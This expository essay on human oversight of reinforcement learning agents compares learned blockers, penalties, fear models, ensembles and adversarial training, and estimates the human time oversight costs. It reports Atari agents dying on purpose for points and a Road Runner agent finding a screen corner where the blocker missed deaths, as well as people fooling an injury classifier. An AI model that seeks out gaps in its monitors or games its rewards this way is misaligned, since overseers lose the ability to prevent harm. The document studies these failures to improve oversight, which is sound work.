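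The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after a block. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies emergency stops, which end the agent's attempt at the task. If a supervisor wrongly stops 1% of safe steps, the chance that a 200-step attempt ends early is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%, so the agent rarely practises the final steps. In HIRL the game continues after a block, so a single false alarm does less harm.

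Pronovost and colleagues propose a method that starts from a partly competent policy and uses the interventions to improve it. In simulation, the method performed well despite high rates of random false alarms. A trained blocker's false alarms are less random because it tends to repeat the same error on similar frames. If it keeps wrongly blocking a move that the task requires, the agent may never complete the task.

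Removing all false alarms would not be enough to make an agent useful. In one experiment by Pronovost and colleagues, a simulated supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether. The stops were justified, but they contained no information about the need to land. An agent in HIRL gets that information from the ordinary reward.

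## Blocking compared with penalties in Pong and Space Invaders

A blocker has to run forever and sometimes stops safe actions, so it is only worth having if penalties alone do not work. Saunders and colleagues tested whether penalties alone work in Pong and Space Invaders by comparing three kinds of agent: one without oversight, one that was blocked and penalized, and one that was only penalized.

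### The agents and the size of the penalty

Saunders and Sastry acted as overseers, blocking moves into the zone at the bottom of the screen in Pong and shots at the player's own barriers in Space Invaders. The penalized agent also started with a human blocking its catastrophic actions. After that, nothing blocked these actions, but the agent lost points for every catastrophe.

The Pong agents learned with A3C, in which a network gives each action a probability and the agent picks its next action at random using those probabilities. The program adjusts the network every 20 steps. The Space Invaders agents used Double DQN, which estimates the return from each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It learns from samples of its last million steps, stored in a replay buffer.

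In Pong, Saunders and colleagues set the penalty 46 points above the best score their agents reached without oversight. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so the final score lies between −21 and 21. Even a catastrophe that turned a total defeat into a perfect win would gain the agent only 42 points, less than the penalty.

They could not do this in Space Invaders because their version of Double DQN clipped rewards, turning each one into +1 or −1 whatever its original size. Shooting a barrier therefore cost the agent exactly as much as hitting one alien earned. Suppose that a forbidden shot led to two extra hits, 10 and 20 steps later. With γ = 0.99, it would return

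−1 + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.72 points,

so the agent would do well to take it. The Space Invaders experiment is therefore a weak test of penalties. Saunders and colleagues mention a modified DQN that might handle larger penalties, but they warn that deep reinforcement learning often copes badly with rewards far outside the usual range.

### Catastrophes and scores

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, which mainly confirms that agents do not avoid them by default. Ordinary Pong gives a player no reason to stay away from the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders the barriers protect the player, but the agents never became good enough to learn to preserve them.

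The blocked agents caused no catastrophes in either game. The penalized agents caused fewer than the agents without oversight, but their rate did not appear to be falling to zero. The exact totals are uncertain. The draft reproduced by Evans reports hundreds of catastrophes for the penalized Pong agent, but a short 2018 version by Saunders and colleagues has a plot whose scale ends at about 80. The scale for Space Invaders runs to 180,000, which suggests that the clipped penalty was a much weaker deterrent.

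Blocked agents improved faster than penalized agents and ended with higher average rewards, but these averages include penalties and so do not measure skill alone. The 2018 plots show average reward in Space Invaders on a scale from −400 to 0, although the game itself never takes points away. The draft makes a more modest claim about Pong, that blocked and penalized agents mastered the game equally fast and both took longer than an agent playing ordinary Pong. Avoiding the forbidden zone slowed learning, but blocking did not slow it further.

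### Why the penalized agent kept failing

Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained agent still proposed catastrophic actions while the blocker was on, to find out why catastrophes persisted in Pong. Without the blocker, each of these actions would have caused a catastrophe. The two plausible causes were A3C's random choices and catastrophic forgetting.

The researchers separated these causes by making the agent always take its most probable action, freezing its network so it stopped learning, or doing both. The table shows how many catastrophic actions the agent proposed per game.

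| How the agent chose its actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing random choice while the agent was still learning increased the attempts more than sixfold, which suggests that random choice was not the main cause. The increase may have occurred because an agent without randomness repeats a mistake whenever it returns to the same position, until training corrects it. Freezing the network cut the random agent's attempts by three quarters. Chance therefore explains some of the attempts, but continued learning appears to cause most of them. The result of zero attempts does not prove that the agent is safe, because even 1,000 games without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of 0.003 per game.

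Saunders and colleagues also tracked the probability that the trained network assigned to a catastrophic action, which varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. According to the draft, it was usually close to the lower figure but occasionally rose until the agent tried the action again.

One would expect this pattern from catastrophic forgetting. A trained agent went about 100,000 frames between attempts. The program updated the network every 20 steps, so it made roughly 5,000 updates between attempts, using experience that contained no catastrophes. Those updates could change the network's output in positions that the agent had not recently visited. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a typical run of DQN on Atari, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of all states.

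A larger penalty might not have helped, because the Pong agent had already learned to avoid the zone and then forgot. In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders says the same cycle of learning and forgetting could lead a self-driving car to run over any number of people during training, although in practice someone would stop the training after the first. Freezing the network would end the cycle, but the agent would also stop improving.

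Forgetting is still a problem for newer methods. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found that methods designed for safety tended to forget more when the task changed, while methods designed to prevent forgetting were less safe. *SafeAdapt* (2026) describes a method that keeps a network's parameters within a range proven to preserve earlier safe behaviour. In two small grid games, this was the only method tested that kept the agent perfectly safe on the old task. But the proof has to cover every safety-critical state, so the method works only when the number of states and actions is finite.

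### When penalties fail for other reasons

An agent can also keep causing harm without forgetting anything. In one test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into the lava. The penalized agent reached a reasonable score but fell into the lava throughout training, while agents with a shield stayed away from it and rarely fell in. With such a small penalty, reaching the goal may have been worth some risk of falling.

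Penalties can also make an agent avoid actions that it needs. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give the example of an agent in a corridor that leads to a staircase. In the corridor, "descend" is useless, so training makes it less likely. Because the network uses the same parameters in every state, "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase, which the agent has not yet reached. Under the conditions of their theorem, its probability there is at most

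e^(−K)/n,

where n is the number of actions and K measures how much suppression has built up. With 10 actions and K = 5, the limit is about 0.07%, compared with 10% at the start of training.

Masking removes invalid actions before the agent chooses. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) found that masking still worked well as the number of invalid actions grew, whereas agents that received penalties sometimes struggled to find even their first reward. HIRL penalizes blocked proposals, so its agents can have the same problem.

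Counting only catastrophes can hide this kind of failure. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, trained agents to cross a simulated city without hitting pedestrians. Their shield learns to estimate whether the whole route to the next intersection is safe, and makes the agent less likely to choose a dangerous route. On one map, shielded agents committed 79% fewer violations than penalized ones, or 99% fewer if the shield had learned its estimates beforehand. On a larger map, the penalized agents committed few violations but never learned to reach their destination.

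Penalties work better when combined with other training signals. *RLVP* (2026) reports high task success and almost no violations when training also included a reward for completing the task, credit for following the rules and demonstrations of compliant behaviour. With a penalty alone, task success fell to zero. The penalized Atari agents had the game's own reward but neither demonstrations nor credit for compliance, so their results do not show the best that penalties can achieve. Even the combined training in *RLVP* did not eliminate violations, which is the standard HIRL sets.

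### Learning to fear danger

The year before HIRL, *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) proposed a remedy for forgetting that uses penalties instead of blocking. The agent learns with DQN, and a second network, the fear model, estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps.

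When a catastrophe happens, the program stores the states just before it as dangerous and the earlier ones from that game as safe. It trains the fear model on equal numbers of both and never discards the dangerous ones. The agent then adjusts its estimate of an action's return towards

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′).

Here r is the reward, max Q(s′, a′) is the best return the agent expects from the next state s′, F(s′) is the estimated danger and λ sets the strength of the fear. If λ is 40 and the fear model estimates the danger at 50%, the agent subtracts 20 points before any catastrophe happens.

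Lipton and colleagues built a simple game to show the problem. A player walks left or right on a hill and earns more the higher it stands, but dies if it goes over the edge. An ordinary DQN agent learned to stop before the edge, but later in training it began to walk uphill wherever it was. Agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 attempts.

They also tried training the ordinary agent more often on its past catastrophes, but this did not help. That result is hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation of forgetting, that the agent fails only because it no longer sees examples of the penalty. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent also needs a warning before it reaches the catastrophe. The warning has to come early enough. When an agent had to balance a pole on a cart, a warning 5 steps ahead sometimes came too late to keep the pole from falling, so they extended it to 20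 steps.

In Atari games, Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe. The fear model raised the score and reduced deaths in Asteroids. In Seaquest, it raised the score but left the death rate about the same. They suggest that the agent may have accepted deaths in exchange for points. Unlike a penalty, a reliable block would not allow this.

Their main theorem does not rule this out, because it limits the reward lost to fear, not the number of catastrophes. For rewards between 0 and 1, fear lowers the best achievable average reward by at most λε, where ε is the probability that the original best policy enters a dangerous state. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01.

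The fear model doesn't need a human to watch the agent, only a way to recognise a catastrophe afterwards. But it learns from catastrophes that have happened, while the HIRL blocker learns from those that a human prevented. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) describes a later fear-based method that can deter an agent after only a few bad examples, though even a few would be too many if the catastrophe were a fatal accident.

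### Using the same blocker on other agents

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the Pong blocker worked on agents other than the A3C agent that had supplied its training data. They used it on A3C agents with different networks and settings, on a Double DQN agent, and on an A3C agent that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophe in these tests, and the agents could still master the game.

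The last agent was a demanding test because it had learned to seek out the catastrophe. However, its earlier training rewarded it only for entering the zone, so it had not learned to look for weaknesses in the blocker. There are also few weaknesses to find in Pong, because the paddle moves only up and down and every agent has to cross the same boundary to enter the zone. A blocker that recognises "down" just above that boundary can stop any agent, whatever its strategy.

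The number of attempts the blocker faced is a better guide to its reliability than the number of frames. The draft reports that the blocker stopped every attempt at a catastrophic action over ten million frames, but at one attempt per 100,000 frames, a trained agent would have tested it only about 100 times. By the rule of three, 100 attempts without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%. Attempts made early in training and by the other agents add evidence, but many were probably near-copies of one another.

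The games suited blocking in other ways too. The forbidden acts were easy to see on the screen, and agents attempted them often enough early on to provide examples. The results therefore support blocking where danger is visible, common at the start and avoidable at the last moment. In Road Runner, which has a wider variety of catastrophes, the blocker let some through.

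## Why the blocker fails on rare and unfamiliar catastrophes

Road Runner was the only one of the three games in which the blocker let catastrophes through, and the only one in which agents learned to profit from them.

### A death that earns points

The player's bird earns points for eating birdseed and for knocking out the coyote. Saunders and colleagues counted every life the bird lost on Level 1 as a catastrophe. The bird usually loses a life when the coyote touches it, which a player can easily avoid there by running away.

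In Road Runner, agents without oversight can learn to die on purpose. If the bird dies at exactly the right moment, it repeats part of Level 1. Researchers already knew this trick as the Score Exploit. Level 2 takes a long time to master, and an agent would score less while learning it than by repeating Level 1, so it can get stuck where a human player would move on.

A blocker that stopped every death on Level 1 would also have prevented the exploit. With the first version of the blocker, deaths were very rare for a long time, apart from some short spikes, but after about 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Saunders and colleagues found from videos of the games that the blocker still stopped the usual exploit, but the agent had discovered another. The bird ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote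 to kill it. The top of the screen looks unlike the rest, which is presumably why the blocker failed there. In preliminary experiments, agents had found different ways past an earlier blocker.

The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames in the blocker's training data, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained it.

| Oversight | Deaths per frame | Deaths per million frames |
|---|---|---|
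| None | 0.005 | 5,000 |
| First blocker | 0.002 | 2,000 |
| Blocker with corrected labels | 0.0001 | 100 |

The death rate for the first blocker is an average over an early period with few deaths and a later period when the blocker failed. The corrected blocker cut deaths to a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, a large improvement for 20 minutes of work. But 100 deaths in a million frames is still far from HIRL's goal of no catastrophic actions.

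Agents that received only penalties kept dying too, although the penalty exceeded the best score they had reached by 15,000 points. At unpredictable times, they got stuck in a way of playing that killed them quickly.

### How learning makes rare misses frequent

In HIRL, the agent receives a penalty only when the overseer blocks an action. If the blocker misses a fatal action, the agent avoids the penalty, and in Road Runner it may also gain points. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so the agent dies that way more often. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a classifier to make mistakes. The agent can find these inputs by chance, without any representation of the blocker.

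An invented example shows how much this can change a blocker's miss rate. Suppose that, of the first 1,000 actions that would kill a new agent, 999 would cause ordinary collisions, which the blocker always stops, and one would cause a death in the corner, which it always misses. The miss rate is 0.1%. The agent then learns from penalties to avoid ordinary collisions and from points to go to the corner. Once nine in ten such actions happen in the corner, the miss rate is 90%, although the blocker hasn't changed. A test on data from the start of training would have measured a miss rate of 0.1%.

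The problem can also stay hidden for a long time. Suppose the agent at first goes to the corner in one game out of 100,000, and each round of training multiplies the odds by 1.5. After 10 rounds, it goes there in about one game in 1,700. After 29 rounds, it does so in more than half of its games. Real training is less regular, but Saunders and colleagues also saw a long quiet period followed by a sudden rise. The first blocker would have looked like a success if they had stopped the experiment at 10 million frames.

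The spikes before 16 million frames occurred because the blocker missed some deaths, not because the agent was exploiting the blocker. The agent's score fell when deaths rose, so it had no reason to keep repeating those deaths.

In Pong, entering the forbidden zone earns no points, so training would not have made an agent that got past the blocker try it again. Even the agent that had learned to seek out the zone no longer received points for entering it. Pong's catastrophes also look much alike, whereas the bird in Road Runner can die in many places. Because the games differ in both the variety of catastrophes and the reward for them, the experiments cannot show which difference mattered more.

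Developers could make catastrophes less rewarding by also penalizing the agent for those they detect afterwards, as Lipton and colleagues did with their fear model. This would be easy in Road Runner, because the game records every lost life. But it would not help with harm that nobody notices, and an agent would still have to cause a catastrophe before it received the penalty.

### Wrong labels, rare catastrophes and new ones

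A blocker can miss a catastrophe because some of its training labels are wrong, or because its training data contains too few similar examples or none at all. More data of the same kind can help with rare catastrophes, but it does little to correct an overseer's repeated mistakes or to cover situations the agent has not yet reached.

Correcting wrong labels in Road Runner reduced deaths by a factor of 20. Labels are least reliable in unusual cases. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had two people judge whether each short passage of fiction in the test data described an injury. The two disagreed about 0.4% of ordinary passages, but about 10% of those that other people had written to fool a classifier. Some of these passages were ambiguous, so even careful labelling would not have settled every case.

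Rare catastrophes are a problem even if every label is correct. Saunders and colleagues estimated that in Space Invaders, the human would have had to label for 70 hours if the researchers had not varied the player's starting position. They could use this solution only because they knew which catastrophes were missing.

Having few examples also limits what anyone can guarantee. Suppose researchers set the blocker's threshold just low enough to catch n labelled catastrophes that they did not use for training. If the next catastrophe comes from the same source, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to have the lowest danger score. The chance that the new one falls below the threshold is therefore

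1/(n + 1).

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which studies guarantees for AI agents that use software tools, points out that the number of labelled catastrophes limits how low a miss rate can be guaranteed without blocking everything. With 120 catastrophes, the number in the Pong data, the lowest rate is about 0.8%. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 9,999 labelled catastrophes.

This calculation no longer holds if new catastrophes differ from the labelled ones. *What Can Be Enforced?* warns that even a change in conditions during a single episode can invalidate the guarantee. The problem is much worse if the agent benefits from catastrophes the blocker misses, because its training then favours the catastrophes that score lowest.

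The blocker's score can also be misleading for a new kind of catastrophe. A low score may mean that the action resembles many safe examples, or that the network has seen nothing similar and happens to produce a low number. The overseer cannot tell which from the score alone.

### Blockers and ensembles in unseen environments

One way to estimate a network's uncertainty is to train several networks separately, as an ensemble, and compare their outputs. The networks start from different random values, so they often make different mistakes in unfamiliar situations. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested both ensembles and blockers in environments that the agents had not seen in training.

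The first environments were five-by-five grids with one lava square and one goal. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for entering the lava, and the game ended after 50 steps if it did neither. In a harder version, the agent saw only the squares around it and uncovered the rest of the map as it moved. After training on a limited number of layouts, the agents had one attempt at each new layout and could not learn from it. Agents that used an ordinary DQN entered the lava in some new layouts even after training on 1,000 others.

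The blocker in these experiments learned from catastrophes that the agent had caused in simulation, so it needed no human labels. It checked actions in the agent's order of preference. If it rejected every action, the game ended, except in Road Runner, where the blocker allowed the least dangerous action. Ending the game is safer in a grid, where nothing happens once the agent stops, but a moving car has no equivalent option.

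The ensemble consisted of nine DQN networks, and the agent chose the action with the highest average estimate. In one layout that Kenton and colleagues describe, an agent using only one of the nine networks would have walked into the lava. The agent using the average of all nine avoided it, as did the agent with the blocker.

Both methods reduced catastrophes in new layouts. But after training on more than 100 layouts, agents with a blocker solved fewer new ones than ordinary DQN agents. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker rejected safe moves. They argue that in the real world, avoiding catastrophes would matter much more than solving most tasks, so the loss may be acceptable.

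The second environment was a simplified version of CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents separately on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels, then combined the agents' choices by majority vote or by averaging. Neither method significantly reduced catastrophes in new levels, although there was a slight improvement when the agents had trained on only 10 levels. Kenton and colleagues did not test a blocker in this game.

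One likely reason is that the catastrophes in CoinRun are not locally avoidable. In the grid, the agent's mistake is the last action, the step into the lava, but in CoinRun it makes the mistake when it jumps, a few steps before it falls into the lava, and can do nothing after that to avoid it.

The ensemble could still provide a warning. Each agent estimates its future reward, and Kenton and colleagues combined the five estimates into a single score,

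U = αμ + βσ,

where μ is their average, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights. Suppose that the estimates are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 in one situation and 4, 4, 3, 4 and −5 in another. Both average 2, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first and about 3.5 in the second. Only the disagreement reveals that one agent expects a disaster.

For agents that had trained on 10 levels, including the disagreement helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less in predicting one within ten steps, or when the agents had trained on more levels. One step before it hits the lava, a jumping agent is usually already in the air, and neither it nor a human can prevent the catastrophe. A useful warning would have to come before the jump, which methods that look several steps ahead aim to provide.

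Disagreement among the networks also fails as a warning when they all have the same gap in their training. If none of them had been trained on examples from the top of the Road Runner screen, they could all rate the corner as safe.

### More rounds of human labelling

Saunders and colleagues recommend further periods of human oversight, which might have helped in Road Runner. A human watching when the agent discovered the corner could have blocked the first fatal action there and labelled it. Instead, the researchers learned of the problem afterwards from videos of the deaths.

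Each round of repairs can fix only the weaknesses that someone has noticed. The agent then keeps training against the repaired blocker and may find another weakness. The human would therefore have to return before the blocker next misses a catastrophic action, which requires some way to detect that the situation has changed.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor that could provide such a signal. The monitor compares a classifier's recent scores with earlier ones and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much. It detected about 87% of the changes in the experiment. When it used the last 100 scores for the comparison, the alarm came about 40 steps after the change on average. False alarms became 5.4 times as frequent with the more varied traffic that a real system receives, unless the monitor was first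 adjusted to that traffic.

A forty-step delay would be short in a game, but even one step can be too long if the first miss is irreparable. Leong also notes that the experiment measured changes in the scores, not losses of accuracy. This would matter in Road Runner because a blocker that misclassifies the corner as safe gives it a low score, as it does ordinary safe frames, so the monitor might not detect the error.

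A system that calls the human for anything unfamiliar will call too often, because most unfamiliar situations are harmless. *CheckVLA* (2026) describes a detector that interrupts a robot when its actions seem to be going wrong. When trained without examples of harmless changes, the detector also reacted to harmless changes in how things looked. Including such examples reduced unnecessary interventions from 14.8% to 6.5%, while the detector remained about as sensitive to real problems. When a human returns to label new situations, it is therefore worth recording the safe ones as well as the catastrophes.

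### Searching for failures before they happen

Researchers can look for weaknesses before the agent finds them, but random testing is a poor way to do this. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. After nearly 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who chose starting positions at random would need more than 300,000 episodes, more than the training took, for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall.

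Uesato and colleagues sped up the search by using records from the agent's training. Earlier versions of the agent fell more often, and usually from similar positions. The researchers trained a network on these falls to estimate the risk of each starting position. To test the finished agent, the program generated 10,000 random positions, selected the one with the highest estimated risk and ran the agent from there. It repeated this until the agent fell.

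Uesato and colleagues report that, for the median humanoid agent, the program found a fall after 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In a driving simulator, where a failure meant hitting a wall, it needed 5 episodes instead of 1,000. The search for a fall took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, though training the network that estimated the risks took another 70 minutes.

Testing only difficult cases makes an agent look less safe than it is, so Uesato and colleagues corrected for this when they estimated the overall failure rate. If the program tests one kind of starting position 50 times as often as random testing would, each failure there counts as one fiftieth of a failure. With this method, they needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of 3 with 95% reliability, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

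They also tried repeating the starting positions that had caused failures during training. This often found failures faster than random testing, but it found none for one humanoid agent. That agent had learned to handle those positions but could still fail from others. The same could happen to a blocker retrained on its known misses.

The search depends on earlier agents failing in ways similar to the finished agent. In Road Runner, the agent found the corner only after 16 million frames, so records from its first few million frames might contain no such deaths. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough if the new failures look nothing like the old ones. They also searched in simulators, where they could let an agent crash as often as necessary.

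Another approach is to predict failures that no test has yet produced. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this for language models, which may refuse every dangerous request in a test and still answer one of the billions they receive in use. For each request in a small test, they estimate the probability p of a harmful answer, even if it is tiny. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities, assuming that for the riskiest of n requests

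−ln p = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. Suppose that the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The curve then predicts about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 requests, and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 later ones. The prediction was within a factor of 10 of the actual value in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. But they assume that the later requests come from the same source as the test requests, and that nobody adapts their requests to what has worked before. A reinforcement learning agent does adapt, because it learns from every action that the blocker misses and that earns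 reward.

### Training a classifier on its own failures

Researchers can add the failures they find to the training data and search again, which is called adversarial training. Ziegler and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used it to try to make a classifier almost perfectly reliable. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and the classifier had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury. For the experiment, the researchers counted each injury that got through as a catastrophe.

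They began with about 166,000 labelled passages and then attacked the classifier in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote passages that described an injury but received a low danger score.
2. Another language model paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the versions that still fooled the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

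After each round, the researchers added the new passages to the training data and trained another classifier. The table compares the original classifier with the one trained on all three rounds.

| Measure | Original | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
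| Misses among 2,447 injuries in ordinary passages | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless ordinary passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Estimated injuries per 100,000 accepted sentences | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Contractors needed twice as long to fool the final classifier, but it was not measurably safer on ordinary passages. Ziegler and colleagues labelled 100,000 passages for this test, and their best and worst classifiers differed by one miss. The estimates of 3.0 and 2.2 injuries are too uncertain to show a difference, since both are compatible with anything from 0 to more than 5.

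Serious failures also remained. Most of the contractors' successful passages described injuries only indirectly, but after about an hour with the tool, one of the researchers got the classifier to accept a sentence in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly, followed by irrelevant details about ships and spies. The results of a search therefore depend heavily on who is searching. Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to write such passages, but it produced many false alarms instead of misses, and its passages were too similar to one another.

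The low miss rate on ordinary passages came largely from a very strict threshold. The final classifier rejected any sentence with a danger score above 0.18%, which removed about a quarter of the harmless sentences. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the language model could try up to 100 times to write an acceptable sentence. An agent that has to act at a particular moment may not have another safe option, so the same threshold could do far more harm.

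The language model in this experiment also did not learn from the classifier's decisions, so it kept producing the same mix of sentences. If developers had rewarded it for sentences that readers found exciting and the classifier accepted, it might have learned to describe injuries in ways the classifier missed, much as the Road Runner agent learned to die in the corner.

*AgentGuard* (2026) shows similar limits in a safeguard that learns from earlier abnormal runs of AI coding agents. In tests with inserted adversarial steps, the safeguard reduced the share of abnormal runs from 69.0% to 26.7%. The share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell, from 49.0% to 42.0%. Not every abnormal run is a catastrophe, but a safeguard that leaves more than a quarter of runs abnormal cannot be the only protection against irreparable harm.

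## How much human time oversight takes

Further rounds of labelling can repair a blocker, but a person has to supply the labels. Saunders and colleagues found that HIRL took an afternoon of a person's time for Pong, but concluded that it could take years for other Atari games.

### The cost formula

The time a human spends overseeing the agent is

C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the average time the human takes to judge one observation, and N is the number of catastrophic actions the blocker needs as examples. The ratio ρ is the number of observations the human has to judge for each catastrophic action that turns up. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so

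C = 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

Nearly all of this time went on safe actions, and the human saw a catastrophic one only about once every two minutes.

Pong took little human time because a new agent often tries to enter the forbidden zone, and because the blocker could learn a simple rule from 120 examples. Saunders and colleagues also considered an agent that has already learned to avoid the zone in a similar game. Its developers might still want a blocker, since they cannot be sure that the agent will avoid the zone as reliably in the new game. If it attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 frames, collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days.

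In Montezuma's Revenge, a character explores a large set of rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the agents of 2017 might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that a human would need at least a year to oversee them. They did not give a more exact figure, but a human needs at least about 0.1 seconds to judge a frame, so 100 million frames would take at least about 2,800 hours.

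| Case | Seconds per frame | Frames to judge | Time without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, new agent | 0.8 | 20,000 | 4.4 hours |
| Pong, agent that already avoids the zone | 0.8 | 12 million | 110 days |
| Montezuma's Revenge, fastest possible judgements | 0.1 | 100 million | 116 days |
| Montezuma's Revenge, judgements as slow as in Pong | 0.8 | 100 million | 2.5 years |

No one can label without a break. At eight hours a day, 116 days of labelling becomes 347 working days.

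### Why a careful agent makes its blocker expensive

The two Pong cases differ only in how careful the agent is, but the careful agent's blocker takes 600 times as much human time to train. The human has to wait for examples of catastrophic actions, and a careful agent rarely produces them.

HIRL makes this problem worse over time because its penalties teach the agent to avoid the actions that the human needs to see again. In Pong, the agent had learned to avoid the zone after about 200,000 frames, and ρ rose from 166 to around 100,000. A more data-efficient agent would reach that point sooner, so Saunders and colleagues warn that it can sometimes increase the human's workload. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, it would help by reaching the distant rooms earlier.

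The 120 examples were also only enough to train the blocker. Showing that it is reliable takes far more. As calculated earlier, a blocker with a 95% chance of stopping all of 1,000 attempts can miss no more than about 1 catastrophic action in 20,000. To establish this with 95% confidence, it would have to catch about

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/19,500) ≈ 58,000

new catastrophic actions in a test without missing one. At Pong's rates, collecting them would take

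0.8 × 166 × 58,000 ≈ 7.7 million seconds, or about 90 days.

Saunders and colleagues do not make this estimate, and it depends on generous assumptions. As in the earlier calculation, the attempts must be independent and the later ones must resemble those in the test. Every label must also be correct, and the agent must keep attempting a catastrophe once every 166 frames, which no agent in the experiment did for long. Even if each agent kept up that rate for 200,000 frames, researchers would need to start again with a new one about 50 times. And if the danger were real, the human would have to stop all 58,000 attempts. An overseer who missed only 1 in 100,000 would have a 56% chance of stopping them all.

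Doing without the blocker might take less human time. A new Pong agent makes 1,000 attempts in about 166,000 frames, which a person could watch in 37 hours instead of spending 90 days testing the blocker. The test saves time only if the blocker later oversees a much more careful agent. At one attempt per 100,000 frames, 1,000 attempts would take 100 million frames, or 2.5 years of watching. This suggests collecting examples from reckless agents and using the blocker on careful ones. But a careful agent's rare attempts may look different from a beginner's, and then the test is weak evidence that the blocker would stop them.

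### Ways to reduce the cost

The most direct way to lower ρ is to start the agent near the danger, as Saunders and colleagues did in Space Invaders to avoid an estimated 70 hours of labelling. They also suggest using agents that explore aggressively at first, or agents that have learned in a simulator to seek out catastrophes. The blocker would still need N examples, so the human would have to stop the same number of attempts in a shorter time.

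A better classifier would lower N. Having the human explain why each blocked action was catastrophic might lower it too. Explanations take time, but the human has to write them only for the rare catastrophic actions. If 60 explanations took 10 seconds each and together halved the number of examples needed in Pong, they would add 10 minutes and save 2.2 hours of watching. The HIRL experiments didn't test this, so the size of the saving is a guess.

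There is less to gain from reducing the time a person takes to judge each frame, because people can judge frames only so fast. But when waiting does no harm, as with a chatbot's replies or many actions of software agents, the system can hold back only the suspicious actions for a person to judge later. Labelling imagined situations also takes human time, but no one is in danger while the person decides.

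### Calling the human only when needed

An agent may spend most of its time far from danger, or in places where the blocker is already reliable. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the human could take breaks at these times. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human might return only when the agent is about to enter a new room. If this left 1% of the 100 million frames to judge, the human's work would fall from 2.5 years to about 9 days.

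Some rule then has to decide when to call the human, and Saunders and colleagues point out that this rule must never miss a catastrophic action. For every new kind of catastrophe, it must either block the action or make sure the human is watching. If the rule fails to call the human for 1% of catastrophic actions, those actions will get through, however attentive the human is. The rule therefore has to be as reliable as a blocker that works alone, and it is just as hard to test.

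A rule for when to call the human can be cruder than the blocker, because an unnecessary call wastes only the human's time, while a false alarm by the blocker interferes with the agent. In Pong, the rule could be to call the human whenever the paddle is in the lower half of the screen. A crude rule is harder to write for unfamiliar dangers, since nobody knows in advance where they are. Researchers have proved limits on how seldom an agent can ask for help and still stay safe, but only under specific assumptions.

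In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) built a system of this kind for robots that learn by imitating a person. The robot calls its supervisor when it is in an unfamiliar state, which the system detects from disagreement within an ensemble of policies. It also calls in familiar states where its estimated chance of completing the task is too low, such as when a ring that it has to place over a peg is wedged against the side.

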